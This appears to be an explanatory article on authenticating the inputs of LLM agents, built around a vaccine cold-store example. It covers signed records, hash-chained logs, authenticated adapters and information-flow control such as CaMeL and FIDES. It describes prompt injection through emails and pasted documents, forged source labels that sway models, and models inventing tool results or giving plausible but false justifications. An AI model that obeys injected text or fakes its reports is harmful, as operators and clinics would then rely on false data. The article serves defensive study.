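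In a short conversation about gardening, the probe gave the parts that were the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being "reasoning". The figure was 83% with all role markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation marked as coming from the user. In this model, text written in the style of reasoning leaves the same internal trace as text marked as reasoning, and when style and marker conflicted, the trace matched the style. Other models gave similar results for text written like a user's message but marked as tool output.

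Finding information in a model's activations with a probe does not by itself show that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues report, however, that the probe's readings predicted the models' later behavior. If they are right, a role marker gives the model only a hint, even when the host software sets it correctly, and the wording of the text can override it.

The position of text in the input can matter more than its label. When Bhowal and colleagues labelled their altered text "Your own earlier finding:", LLaVA-Med adopted the altered conclusion 16.0% of the time. When they put the same text where the model's own reasoning normally goes, it did so 73.5% of the time. MedGemma's rate rose less, from 45.9% to 61.6%.

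### When following the label makes sense

It would be a mistake to read all of this as stupidity on the models' part. People defer to experts too, usually with good reason, and a model that ignored sources altogether would be worse at most jobs. In Ravikiran and Vohra's test, the models' accuracy was 49.9% with the harmless sentence, 84.9% when the expert named the right option and 30.0% when the expert named a wrong one. On those figures, following the expert pays off overall if the expert is right more than about 36% of the time:

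(49.9 − 30.0) / (84.9 − 30.0) ≈ 0.36

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) points out that most studies of authority measure how often a model follows a labelled source, but not whether the extra changes in its answers fix errors or create them. Ravikiran and Vohra used two versions of each question, one with an expert who was right and one with an expert who was wrong, so their experts were right half the time. Real experts may be right much more often in their own subject.

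Some models also discount weak sources sensibly. Suppose a question has ten options, and a source that is right 90% of the time spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong ones. The source names option X with probability 0.9 if X is right, and with probability 0.1/9, or about 0.011, if another option, Y, is right. An answer of X from this source should therefore multiply the odds of X against Y by 81. The factor is 9 for a source that is right 50% of the time and 2.25 for one that is right 20% of the time. Gemma's switch rates of 58.6%, 8.8% and 1.3% fall in the same order, while Qwen's rates are flat and do not fit any such calculation.

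Names can also carry real information. In the study by Khan and colleagues, models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine but only 19% when it was computer vision, which is a reasonable way to use the journal's name. Song and colleagues showed how models can learn to rely on a name and continue to do so when it no longer helps. They trained three models to pick the better of two products from invented shops, and in 80% of the training pairs the better product carried the same shop's name. Afterwards the models chose that shop 70 to 75% of the time even when the two products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, no preference formed. Rebalancing the training data also removed the models' existing preference for Amazon over three rivals.

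*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how models choose between equally plausible but conflicting facts. It distinguishes presumed credibility (general assumptions about a source) from reputed credibility (what third parties report about it). Both concern how much to believe a source once its identity is known, so neither helps if someone else has used the source's name.

The case for deference depends on how often the label is honest. Take the source that is right 90% of the time, and suppose that one label in ten comes from a person who wants the answer to be X and will attach the expert's name to X whatever the truth. The factor of 81 then drops to about 8:

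(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1) ≈ 8.3

If half the labels come from someone who invents them, a label should raise the odds of X over Y by a factor of less than 2. A model that initially assigns Y twenty times the probability of X should switch to X if all the labels are honest, but keep Y if one in ten is invented. The prompt looks the same in both cases, so the model cannot determine from it whether to switch.

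### Using a model as its own verifier

Developers cannot rely on a model to judge whether a source label is genuine if a forger can copy the label exactly. For other labels, the experiments suggest that the model's errors would favour the forger, because in most of these tests authoritative words made a model more likely to accept a claim.

Models also respond to the form of a name more than to the organisation behind it. In one of Khan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when it was identified by its full name, but 53% of the time when it was identified by its X handle. The researchers warn that impersonators could exploit gaps like this.

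Asking a model to rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents seems to add little. In a preliminary test in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model did this before rewriting its answers, and its score on a truthfulness benchmark rose from 85.03 to 85.19. This is only indirect evidence, because the test concerned the quality of documents rather than forged origins.

A panel of models offers limited protection against forged source names. For ten of the twelve most common websites in Song and colleagues' study, no model preferred a site that another model avoided. If models from different companies react to the same names in the same way, a forged name that gets past one will often get past the others.

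A model's explanation may not reveal that a source label led it to a wrong answer. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a case in which a small open model was told that an authority favoured a wrong answer, and changed a medical definition to fit that answer. A reviewer who did not know the correct definition would have seen a consistent argument.

Models resist false claims much better when they can work out the answer themselves. Zhu and colleagues showed GPT-5.5 a misleading earlier solution to school arithmetic problems, and the model never adopted the wrong answer. DeepSeek Chat, given a stronger hint in Chinese, did so 7.5% of the time. This suggests that the distributor's agent can be useful for a limited set of checks, those where it can work out the answer itself. For example, it has a good chance of noticing if a record from the cold store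 lists six temperatures and an average that doesn't match them.

The agent cannot calculate last night's temperature in fridge-17 and must rely entirely on the record, so an impressive label can influence its decision more. If the distributor's software can establish that a record failed a check, withholding the record from the model is safer than passing it on marked "unverified", because the model may not give the mark enough weight.

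## What does a signed record prove, and how is it checked?

Software can withhold a forged fridge-17 record only if genuine records contain something a forger can't produce. In a signed record, this is a single digital signature that covers the reading and its origin, time and context. Each field an engineer leaves out of the signature is unprotected, which makes some attack possible.

### Building the record

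Suppose the distributor's server asks fridge-17 for its highest temperature since Monday noon and receives this reply:

```
type:       storage reading, version 1
source:     fridge-17
request:    highest temperature since 2026-10-05 12:00 UTC
requester:  release-agent
data:       4.1 °C
time:       2026-10-07 07:30 UTC
nonce:      5c0e91d7...
signature:  8b41f6a2...
```

The refrigerator computes the signature over all the lines above it. The table shows what can go wrong if the signature leaves out a field. The "middleman" is someone who controls a gateway between the refrigerator and the server and can change whatever passes through it.

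| Field left out | Attack that then succeeds |
|---|---|
| Type | Fridge-17 also signs calibration reports. An attacker submits the 4.1 °C from a calibration test as a storage reading. |
| Source | The manufacturer installed the same key in two refrigerators. A reading from fridge-16 passes as one from fridge-17. |
| Request | The middleman asks for the lowest temperature instead of the highest and forwards the signed answer. The nonce is correct because he forwarded that too. |
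| Requester | Fridge-17 sends simulated values to the engineers' test agent. The middleman makes the request in the test agent's name and gives the answer to the release agent. |
| Data | The middleman replaces 9.4 with 4.1. If the signature covers the number but not the unit, he can pass off 4.1 °F, which is −15.5 °C. |
| Time | A year later, an inspector can't tell when fridge-17 made the record, so the distributor can claim that it covers the whole week. |
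| Nonce | The server accepts timestamps up to five minutes old. Someone resends an answer from just before the cooling failed. |

Both sides also need a fixed rule for turning the fields into bytes, and the rule must not turn two different records into the same bytes. Suppose one controller signs for several refrigerators and simply joins each name to its reading. A reading of 14.1 °C in fridge-1 and one of 4.1 °C in fridge-11 both become `fridge-114.1`, so a signature on the bad reading also verifies for the good one. *Warrant Certificate Authorities (WCA)* (Bondar, 2026) proposes a protocol for signing the answers that AI agents get from outside sources. The protocol prevents this problem by putting each field's length before it.

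Software can also break a signature by accident. JSON, the text format that most web services use, allows the same number to be written as 4.1 or 4.10 and doesn't fix the order of fields. A program that reads a record and saves it again may therefore change the bytes without changing the meaning. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this problem with a binary format that allows only one encoding for each value.

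### Checking the record

The server rebuilds the signed bytes from its own copies of the request and the nonce, not from the copies in the reply, and checks the signature with fridge-17's public key. If the signature is valid, someone used the corresponding private key to sign exactly these bytes.

The server then has to establish whose key it is. It follows the chain from fridge-17's certificate to the manufacturer's key, which is the server's trust anchor, and checks every signature and expiry date along the way. It must also check that every certificate above fridge-17's permits its holder to issue certificates. Otherwise, anyone who stole fridge-18's key could use it to sign a certificate for a false "fridge-17", and the chain would look complete.

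A verifier also has to check whether the signing key has been revoked. Fetching a new list of revoked keys for every reading is slow, so verifiers keep a copy for a while. Bondar recommends keeping it for at most 24 hours, which means a thief could go on using a stolen key for up to a day after its revocation. The distributor also has to decide what to do when it can't reach the revocation server. Holding a shipment for an hour does little harm compared with releasing spoiled vaccine, so here the distributor's server should refuse the reading.

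The server checks freshness by confirming that the nonce belongs to an open request, then closes the request so that a second copy fails. Bondar requires nonces of at least 16 random bytes. That gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, too many for anyone to collect answers in advance.

A record can pass all these tests and still come from the wrong signer. For example, fridge-18 has a valid certificate from the same manufacturer, and if someone tampers with its software, it can sign a fresh statement about the temperature in fridge-17. The server therefore needs a list of which signers may report on which subjects. Fridge-17 may report its own temperature, but it cannot detect which shipment is inside it. If the agent must decide about shipment S-204, it also needs a record from the warehouse system, signed with the warehouse's key, that places S-204 in fridge-17.

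### The Warrant Certificate Authority protocol

Bondar's protocol applies these checks to every answer an agent gets from an outside source. It is meant to prevent what Bondar calls "semantic laundering", in which an agent treats a weak claim as reliable because it arrived through a trusted tool. When a source organisation registers, an authority audits it and issues it a certificate for a field of knowledge, such as pharmacology. The authority does not judge individual answers. Bondar argues that a component that certified content would make mistakes, and its "certified" label would then become another way to launder weak claims. A warrant certificate could have the same effect if people read it as approval of the content.

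For each answer, the source computes:

signature = Sign( source's private key, SHA-256( query ‖ response ‖ timestamp ‖ nonce ‖ agent ID ) )

The five signed fields do not include the source's name, so the verifier infers it from the key. This works as long as no two sources share a key.

A component called the provenance layer stands between the agent and its sources and handles each call in eight steps:

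1. It records the query, the nonce, the agent's ID and the local time.
2. It looks up the source in a registry and checks that its certificate is valid.
3. It forwards the query, agent ID and nonce to the source over an authenticated connection.
4. It receives the answer, the time and the signature.
5. It verifies the signature and rejects the answer if the check fails.
6. It combines the signed answer, the source's certificate and the chain of authorities above it into a "warrant certificate".
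7. It adds all of this to a hash-chained log.
8. It gives the agent either the answer with its warrant certificate or a notice of rejection.

A rejected answer must never enter the model's input. That is the safer choice given how little weight models put on warning labels.

The protocol does not fully settle whether a signer is entitled to speak on a subject. Certificates name a field of knowledge, but Bondar says the protocol does not defend against a mismatch between source and field, so the distributor would still need its own list. The draft's ten fields range from genomics to court records, and none of them suits data from a refrigerator.

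Organisations could adopt the protocol in stages:

| Level | What it requires | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, as in most current agent systems | Exploratory research |
| 1 | A log of which source gave which answer, with or without signatures | General information retrieval |
| 2 | Signed answers, certified keys and verification of each signature | Business intelligence |
| 3 | All of level 2, plus signed queries, a hash-chained log and no route around the provenance layer | Medical, legal and financial decisions |

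Level 3 also requires a safeguard against agents that write to a source and later cite it. Releasing a vaccine would presumably count as a medical decision and therefore need level 3.

WCA is one person's proposal. Bondar submitted it on 1 March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can send to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft expired on 2 September 2026, and no second version seems to have appeared. It describes no deployment, and its estimate that the cryptography takes less than a millisecond per query is not based on a test of the protocol.

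Persuading sources to take part would probably be harder than the cryptography. Each one would have to run a signing service, protect a key and pass an audit, normally every year. An agent that accepted only signed answers could not use most of the web.

WCA covers what an agent received from a source, while two other Internet-Drafts from 2026 cover what an agent did. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a data format for an agent's sessions, and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines signed receipts for its actions.

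### Signed prompts, tool results, transcripts and reasoning

A signature on a prompt can show who gave an instruction and what it permits. In the system that Rajagopalan and Rao built, each prompt that an agent derives from an earlier one includes the earlier prompt's signature and the user's original request. The new prompt can use only the permissions that the earlier prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow. Suppose the warehouse manager asks the agent to decide about S-204 and lets it read temperatures. If a malicious document leads the agent to write a new prompt, "raise the limit to 12 °C", the agent's signature will be valid, but the software will refuse the prompt because the original request did not allow changes to the limit. The system would still accept a false temperature, because the agent is permitted to read temperatures.

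*System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) proposes treating any input text like signed software. A checkpoint would verify the signature against a list of accepted keys before the text reached the model. This is close to level 2 of WCA, except that the text's supplier could sign it ahead of time rather than in response to a particular request.

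A signature can also expose a tool result that a model invented. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools issues a receipt for each call, containing a message authentication code computed with a key that the model never sees. If the model claims to have checked fridge-17 without doing so, it has no valid receipt for that check. The code covers the call's identifier, tool name, time, and hashes of the input and output. It does not cover other fields in the receipt, such as the number of results, so a verifier should recompute those from the stored output.

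An outsider learns little from a receipt if the party under suspicion holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares schemes by who signs. In one scheme, Agent Receipts, the agent's own platform signs, so the operator holds the key. *Notarized Agents* proposes that the service receiving the agent's request should sign instead. In the distributor's case, the carrier would sign for the shipment it collected, using a key the distributor doesn't have.

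Either the user or the company could forge a chat transcript, so *VCT* has both sign. It chains each question and answer to the previous pair, lets a conversation branch when the user edits an earlier question, and combines all of a user's conversations into a single hash. The user and the company's server sign that hash after every change, so neither side can later deny it.

The signatures on Anthropic's thinking blocks, which also work through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, have a narrower purpose. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), they let the provider authenticate continuity but don't let a third party verify provenance. The paper also reports that OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls checks a call's structure but does not sign the call, and that Amazon's Bedrock service logs calls without signing each one.

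### Content Credentials in photos and video

Photos and videos can carry signed records, called Content Credentials, inside the file. C2PA, a group founded in 2021 whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, maintains the standard for them. Suppose a driver sends the distributor's agent a photo of the display on fridge-17. The record in the file, called a manifest, starts with assertions, which are separate statements about things like the camera, the time and any edits. One assertion contains a hash of the image data, which binds the manifest to this file. A short document called the claim lists the hashes of all the assertions, and the signer signs the claim.

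One signature therefore covers both the image and its assertions. If someone changes a pixel, the image no longer matches its hash, and a changed assertion no longer matches the claim. To find out who signed, the validator follows the signing certificate to a trust list of accepted certificate authorities. When someone edits the photo in software that supports the standard, the new manifest can include the old one, so the viewer can trace the image back to the camera.

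A valid manifest shows what the signer asserted about the file and that the file has not changed since it was signed. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains that it does not show that the assertions are accurate, that nothing happened before the first signature, or that the signer deserves trust. For example, the driver could get a valid manifest by photographing a screen showing an old picture of the refrigerator. Some Sony cameras record 3D depth data along with the image, which can help reveal this trick.

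A missing manifest is usually weak evidence of forgery, because most genuine images have no manifest and copying often removes it from those that do. In the earlier Bayesian example, a missing signature cut the probability that a record was genuine from 0.8 to 0.04, because 99% of genuine records had one. If only 5% of genuine photos and 1% of forged ones had a valid manifest, a missing manifest would lower the probability only from 0.8 to 0.79.

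### Logs that their owner cannot rewrite

A signed record covers one answer. To show what an agent received and did over a month, the distributor needs a log, and a hash chain makes changes to the log visible. A toy hash is enough to show how. Take the previous hash, multiply it by 10, add the new reading in tenths of a degree, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0. Here is a log of three readings, followed by the same log after the distributor has changed the second reading and recomputed the hashes:

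| Entry | True reading | Hash | Forged reading | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 41 | 4.1 | 41 |
| 2 | 9.4 | (410 + 94) mod 97 = 19 | 4.2 | (410 + 42) mod 97 = 64 |
| 3 | 4.3 | (190 + 43) mod 97 = 39 | 4.3 | (640 + 43) mod 97 = 4 |

If the distributor changes only the reading, entry 2 no longer matches its hash of 19. If it also changes the 19 to 64, entry 3 no longer matches its hash. But if it recomputes every later hash, the chain is consistent and ends in 4, and an inspector who sees only this version finds nothing wrong. SHA-256 does not prevent this, since anyone can compute it. The distributor's own signature doesn't either, since the distributor can sign the new chain. Fridge-17's signature on each reading would stop the distributor from inventing the 4.2, but not from deleting the entry and chaining the other two together.

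The remedy is to give someone else the latest hash before anyone has a reason to cheat. If an inspector received the hash 39 on Monday evening and the chain ends in 4 on Wednesday, the inspector knows that someone rewrote it, even without having seen the readings. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, lets operators fetch the latest hash for this purpose and store it where nobody can overwrite it.

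Checking one entry in a long chain means recomputing every later hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until only one hash, the root, remains. In a log of eight entries, three hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs under the root. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which the proof for a log of 80 million events was about 3 KB.

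A transparency log is a log of this kind that publishes signed roots and proves that entries have only been added between one root and the next. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records website certificates. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) adapts the idea to agents and assigns the log to a custodian independent of the agent's operator. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) adds signed evidence about the system that produced each record.

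The custodian can cheat too, by showing one version of the log to the inspector and another to the distributor. Both versions will pass every check until the inspector and distributor compare the roots they received. In *VCT*, a user's devices automatically compare their roots with each other.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested which layer catches which kind of tampering. They attacked ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events:

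| Attack | Hash chain | Plus Merkle tree | Plus roots on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 9 of 10 caught | 10 | 10 |
| Delete an entry | 9 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Change the order | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0 of 10 | 0 | 10 |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because no later entry could reveal them. The results follow almost directly from the design, so they mainly confirm that the program works as intended. They also depend on the roots reaching the blockchain. With one event per second and one root for every 100 events, an intruder can still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of events unnoticed.

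A blockchain is useful when the parties have no outsider they all trust. The distributor and its health inspector could agree that the inspector keeps the hashes, which costs almost nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that storing roots for 100,000 events would cost about $6,900 on the main Ethereum blockchain and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the prices.

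Such logs are permanent, which can conflict with a duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* hashes fingerprints of the content, so the operator can erase old content and still verify the chain. The log then proves that a decision took place but no longer shows what the agent read.

### What signing and logging cost

Signed records require little computing time and storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event for their full system, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because the program had to sign a root for the blockchain. A refrigerator that logs every ten minutes produces 52,560 events a year, which would fill about 27 MB at 512 bytes each.

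*AuditWeave* (2026) reports that its program chained about 44,600 events per second on one processor core, or 22 microseconds each. Chaining took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list in memory, but a call to a language model typically takes at least a thousand times as long as chaining an event.

Double signatures and branching conversations take more computing. In the Python prototype of *VCT*, an update took about 0.3 milliseconds in a nearly empty account and about 7 milliseconds in one with 100 conversations. Merging changes from several devices took 18.5 milliseconds in the larger account, partly because the prototype recomputes more of the tree than it needs to. In a test with 21 KB of text, the security data added 0.9% to storage. The times exclude the network and the model, and none of the measurements include the work of issuing certificates, protecting keys and replacing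 devices, which probably costs a company more than the computing does.

### Tracing one decision back to its inputs

Suppose a clinic receives shipment S-204, finds that the vaccine has spoiled, and complains to the health inspector. The agent released the shipment at 07:31 on Wednesday. The inspector wants to know whether the release followed the rules and what data the agent had at the time.

A check of this kind needs a precise claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) requires an operator to name the policy and its version, the actions and dates the claim covers, the records that would show whether it is true, and who writes each record. "Our agent releases only safe shipments" is too vague, but "Every shipment that the agent released in October met version 3 of the release policy" could be precise enough if the policy names the temperature range and the required approval.

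The inspector starts with the carrier's own record that it collected S-204 at 07:40, then uses the shipment number to find the entry for the release in the agent's log. That entry should give the exact command, the model and policy versions, the approval, and the hashes of everything in the model's input. Clearly labelled fields make entries much easier to find. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log by keyword for one particular safety check, they got 79 matches, of which one was correct. A search by field returned only the correct one. They wrote both the log and the queries, so the difference may be smaller in real investigations.

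If the policy requires a person to approve each release, the inspector needs proof that someone approved this shipment before it left. A "user confirmed" line in the agent's log is weak evidence because the agent's own software wrote it. Zhao and colleagues require a separate authorisation server to issue a permission naming the exact action, and in a worked example about emails, a confirmation in the chat window without such a permission counts as a violation. Even a proper permission shows only that somebody approved from that account, not whether they understood what they were approving.

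The inspector then checks the inputs. The stored reading from fridge-17 should match its hash in the log, and its signature should verify with a certificate that was valid on Wednesday morning. Suppose the manufacturer revoked that certificate on Friday, after someone stole the signing key on Thursday. The reading is still good evidence if it was signed on Wednesday, but the thief can write any date into a new record. The inspector therefore can't rely on the record's own timestamp and needs an outside witness who received a hash covering the reading before the theft. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals records of entire agent runs, gets a signed timestamp from an outside service for this reason.

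The software can record that the reading reached the model, but this does not show that the reading led to the release. Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software recorded, links that someone inferred afterwards, and links that the agent reported itself. The agent's statement "I released S-204 because the highest temperature was 4.1 °C" is of the last kind, which is the weakest. To test it, the inspector could run the same model again with a reading of 9.4 °C and see whether it still releases the shipment. The model must still be available, and the inspector would have to repeat the test many times because models choose words partly at random. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) ties each statement in an agent's report to a specific passage of tool output, so the inspector can at least check whether the passage supports the statement.

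### Events that nobody recorded

Suppose the agent also released a second shipment that morning, without approval, and its software never logged it. The log would be identical to one from a morning without the second release, so no rule that reads only the log can distinguish the two mornings, just as no rule could distinguish Monday's genuine fridge-17 record from the manager's typed copy. Zhao and colleagues prove this formally and show that signatures, hash chains and outside witnesses for the log do not help, because there is no entry to sign, chain or witness.

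Comparing the log with a record that the agent does not write can reveal what the log omits. In the email example that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, the agent's signed log contains three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway's record shows four. They also cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent's software. A hash chain over the software's own log detected none, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

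For the distributor, the outside record could be scans of every pallet leaving through a gate run by a team that does not control the agent. The inspector compares the scans with the log to find releases that were never logged and logged releases that never took place. This comparison is unreliable if pallets can leave by another door, because the gate would not scan them.

A claim about all releases is easier to disprove than to confirm. One shipment that the agent demonstrably released without permission disproves "a person approved every release", provided the server's list of permissions is complete. Confirming the claim requires evidence that no pallet could leave without passing the gate. If a disk failure has destroyed the list for the hour of a release and no trace of a permission remains, Zhao and colleagues would call that release "undecidable", since the missing record may have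 contained one.

The same limit applies inside the refrigerator. A gap in the sequence numbers shows that a signed reading never arrived. But if someone unplugged the probe between 2 and 3 a.m., fridge-17 took no readings and used no sequence numbers, so the only trace is an hour's gap between two signed times. A verifier that checks the signatures and sequence numbers but not the time between readings will accept that log as complete.

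## Which component should attach the source label?

Checking a signature helps the distributor only if the result is recorded as a label and used in deciding whether to release a shipment. Ordinary software between the source and the model should attach this label, because the sender can lie, and the model can't check signatures and may ignore even a correct label. An authenticated adapter, for example, verifies the source's identity and writes the source label itself.

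### How an authenticated adapter works

The adapter for fridge-17 does five things in order:

1. It opens a connection to an address in its own configuration. It ignores addresses that arrive in messages, because a forger could supply them.
2. It authenticates the other end. Fridge-17 can sign each reading or present a certificate when the connection opens. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* suggests mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates.
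3. It discards any label that came with the data. From the original record it keeps the number 4.1 and drops "device: fridge-17" and "verified: true".
4. It writes its own label from what it has verified: the name registered for the key, the kind of check, and the time.
5. It passes the value and the label to the host software as separate fields. The model may see a copy of the label, but no decision depends on that copy.

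The host software then holds something like this:

```
value:  4.1 °C
label:  source = fridge-17, signature valid, received 2026-10-07 07:30:02 UTC
```

If the warehouse manager types the same reading into the chat, the adapter for user messages labels it "text from the warehouse manager's account", regardless of what the manager writes. The two readings can be identical and still get different labels, because the label depends only on the route each one takes.

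*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) presents a system based on this rule, in which each channel has its own rank. One version ranks a user's request above data that the same user pastes. The manager could then ask the agent to act on shipment S-204, but the same request inside a document he pasted would have no effect.

The distributor now has to trust the adapter. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists correct labelling at the point of capture as an assumption, because a signature cannot guarantee it. If an engineer registers fridge-16's key under the name fridge-17, the adapter will put the wrong name on every reading from fridge-16, and all later checks will still pass.

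### Why every path needs an adapter

Shkolnikov cites a 1972 computer security report for three properties that an enforcing component needs: nobody can tamper with it, the system always invokes it, and it is small enough to verify completely. Developers can easily overlook the second property. Suppose the fridge-17 adapter works perfectly, but the agent can also search a shared mailbox, load notes from an earlier session, and open a spreadsheet that the manager can edit. If any of these can fill in the temperature, the manager can bypass the adapter. Every path needs its own adapter, and the software that decides on releases should refuse any temperature without a label.

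The default for unlabelled data therefore matters. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. Values are trusted and public by default, so if a developer forgets to label a source, its data counts as trusted. In a cold store, the lowest level of trust is the safer default.

Data can also reach an agent through stored memory. Giovanny and colleagues simulated one agent passing its stored memory to another and altered the memory in 40 cases, half in transit and half in the receiving store. A hash check on arrival detected all 40 alterations and flagged no clean transfers.

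### Email, websites and tool servers

An adapter can only label what it can verify, which for some sources is not much. In an email assistant, for example, the sender's software writes the name and address at the top of a message. DKIM, an email-signing standard, lets a mail server sign the body and selected header lines on behalf of a domain, which publishes the public key. A valid signature identifies the domain but not the person who wrote the message.

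The signing domain may also differ from the domain in the visible address. A message that appears to come from the refrigerator manufacturer can carry a valid signature from a bulk-mailing company. A second standard, DMARC, closes this gap by checking that the visible domain matches one that passed DKIM or a related test. The adapter should therefore label the message "domain coldchain.example, DKIM valid, matches visible address" rather than "from Anna Weber", because an intruder in a colleague's mailbox would pass the same checks as Anna.

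Most websites don't sign their content. But when an adapter fetches a page over TLS, the encryption used for "https" addresses, the site's certificate shows which domain the adapter reached, so the label can give the domain and the time. A cheap thermometer on a cable has no key, so its label can identify it only as "input 3 of the controller". Such labels are useful as long as they record what the adapter checked, because a release policy can then require a stronger check.

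Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Authorisation is optional in its November 2025 specification. Servers on the web should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting access, while local servers take their credentials from the environment they run in. An adapter needs to identify the server, whereas OAuth lets the server check which client may use it. The client identifies a web server by its TLS certificate, which a local server normally doesn't have.

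The format for tool results in that version has no standard field for a signature, so a server and client that use signatures must agree on their own method. An adapter for an MCP server can therefore label a result "from the server at this address", but can label it "from fridge-17" only if the result contains fridge-17's signature. RAND's guide repeats Microsoft's advice to put MCP servers behind a gateway that controls access, which limits who can call the servers but does not authenticate the data they relay.

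### Proving to an outsider what a website sent

Suppose the manufacturer's website shows fridge-17's temperature without signing it, and the health inspector wants proof of what the page displayed on Wednesday. A TLS connection authenticates the page to the adapter but doesn't prove its origin to anyone else, because both ends share the session keys and the distributor could have used them to forge the page.

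TLSNotary, an open-source project, solves this by splitting the client's session keys between the distributor and a second party, the notary. The two run the client's cryptography jointly without revealing their parts of the keys to each other. To the website, the connection looks like any other. Neither party has the full keys while the page arrives, so the distributor cannot forge the response on its own. The distributor commits to the data it received, and the notary signs that commitment. Later the distributor can show the inspector the temperature and keep the rest of the page hidden.

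DECO, which researchers at Cornell published in 2020, also splits the keys between the client and a verifier. The client must commit to the response before the verifier releases its part of the key. The client can then use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The distributor could prove that the temperature on the page was below 8 °C and reveal nothing else. Neither system requires changes to the website.

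Both systems assume that the website's key and certificate are sound, and that the client does not collude with the notary or verifier. If those two collude, they can put the keys together and forge any page. The inspector therefore has to act as the notary or verifier, or trust whoever does. The protocol also has to run while the page loads, so it can't authenticate a page saved earlier. The proof covers only what the site sent to one visitor in one session, and the site can send other visitors something else.

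### How labels survive processing

Agents usually combine and summarise inputs before acting on them, and each result needs a label too. The usual rule is that a result gets the label of its least trusted input. Suppose the model summarises fridge-17's reading, the warehouse record for S-204, and an email from an unknown sender. The summary gets the email's label, even if the model seems to have used only the other two, because nobody can reliably tell which inputs shaped a model's output.

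*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes more detailed labels that list everyone who could have written the data. When two values are combined, the new label includes every name on either list. For secrecy, each label lists who may read the data, and the combined label keeps only the names on both lists. If the distributor and the inspector may read a temperature, and the distributor and a clinic may read a price, only the distributor may read a report that contains both.

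Code then compares the labels with a policy before any action takes place. In the cold store, a model can propose a release but not approve one. The policy could allow the release only if the temperature carries fridge-17's label with a valid signature, the location carries the warehouse system's label, and the request came from someone with permission.

Under the least-trusted-input rule, once an agent has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards carries the email's label, and a strict policy blocks most of its later actions. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, reduce this problem by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the work.

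### CaMeL and FIDES

*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues that uses two models and an interpreter. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program, calls the tools, and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

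For shipment S-204, the program might be:

```
reading = read_fridge("fridge-17")
email   = read_email("carrier")
pickup  = quarantined_model("extract the pickup time", email)
if 2 <= reading.min and reading.max <= 8:
    release("S-204", pickup)
```

A command hidden in the carrier's email cannot add a step to the program, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. The attacker can still change the pickup time. The tag on `pickup` shows that the value came from the email, so the policy can block its use.

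In FIDES, from Microsoft, wrappers around the tools attach the labels. FIDES shows the planning model trusted results and hides only results that would lower the model's trust level. The model receives a name such as `#read_emails_0` in place of the hidden text and can pass that name to another tool. To get information about the text, it can query a quarantined model, which answers in a fixed format such as yes or no.

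Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted text, because an attacker can influence only one bit. This makes sense when the question is whether an email asks for a meeting. But in the cold store, the decision to release or hold is itself one bit, so an attacker who controls that bit controls the outcome. The version of FIDES that Costa and colleagues tested did not include this feature.

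They ran it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. The table shows the share of tasks completed with GPT-4o when no attack took place:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
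| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

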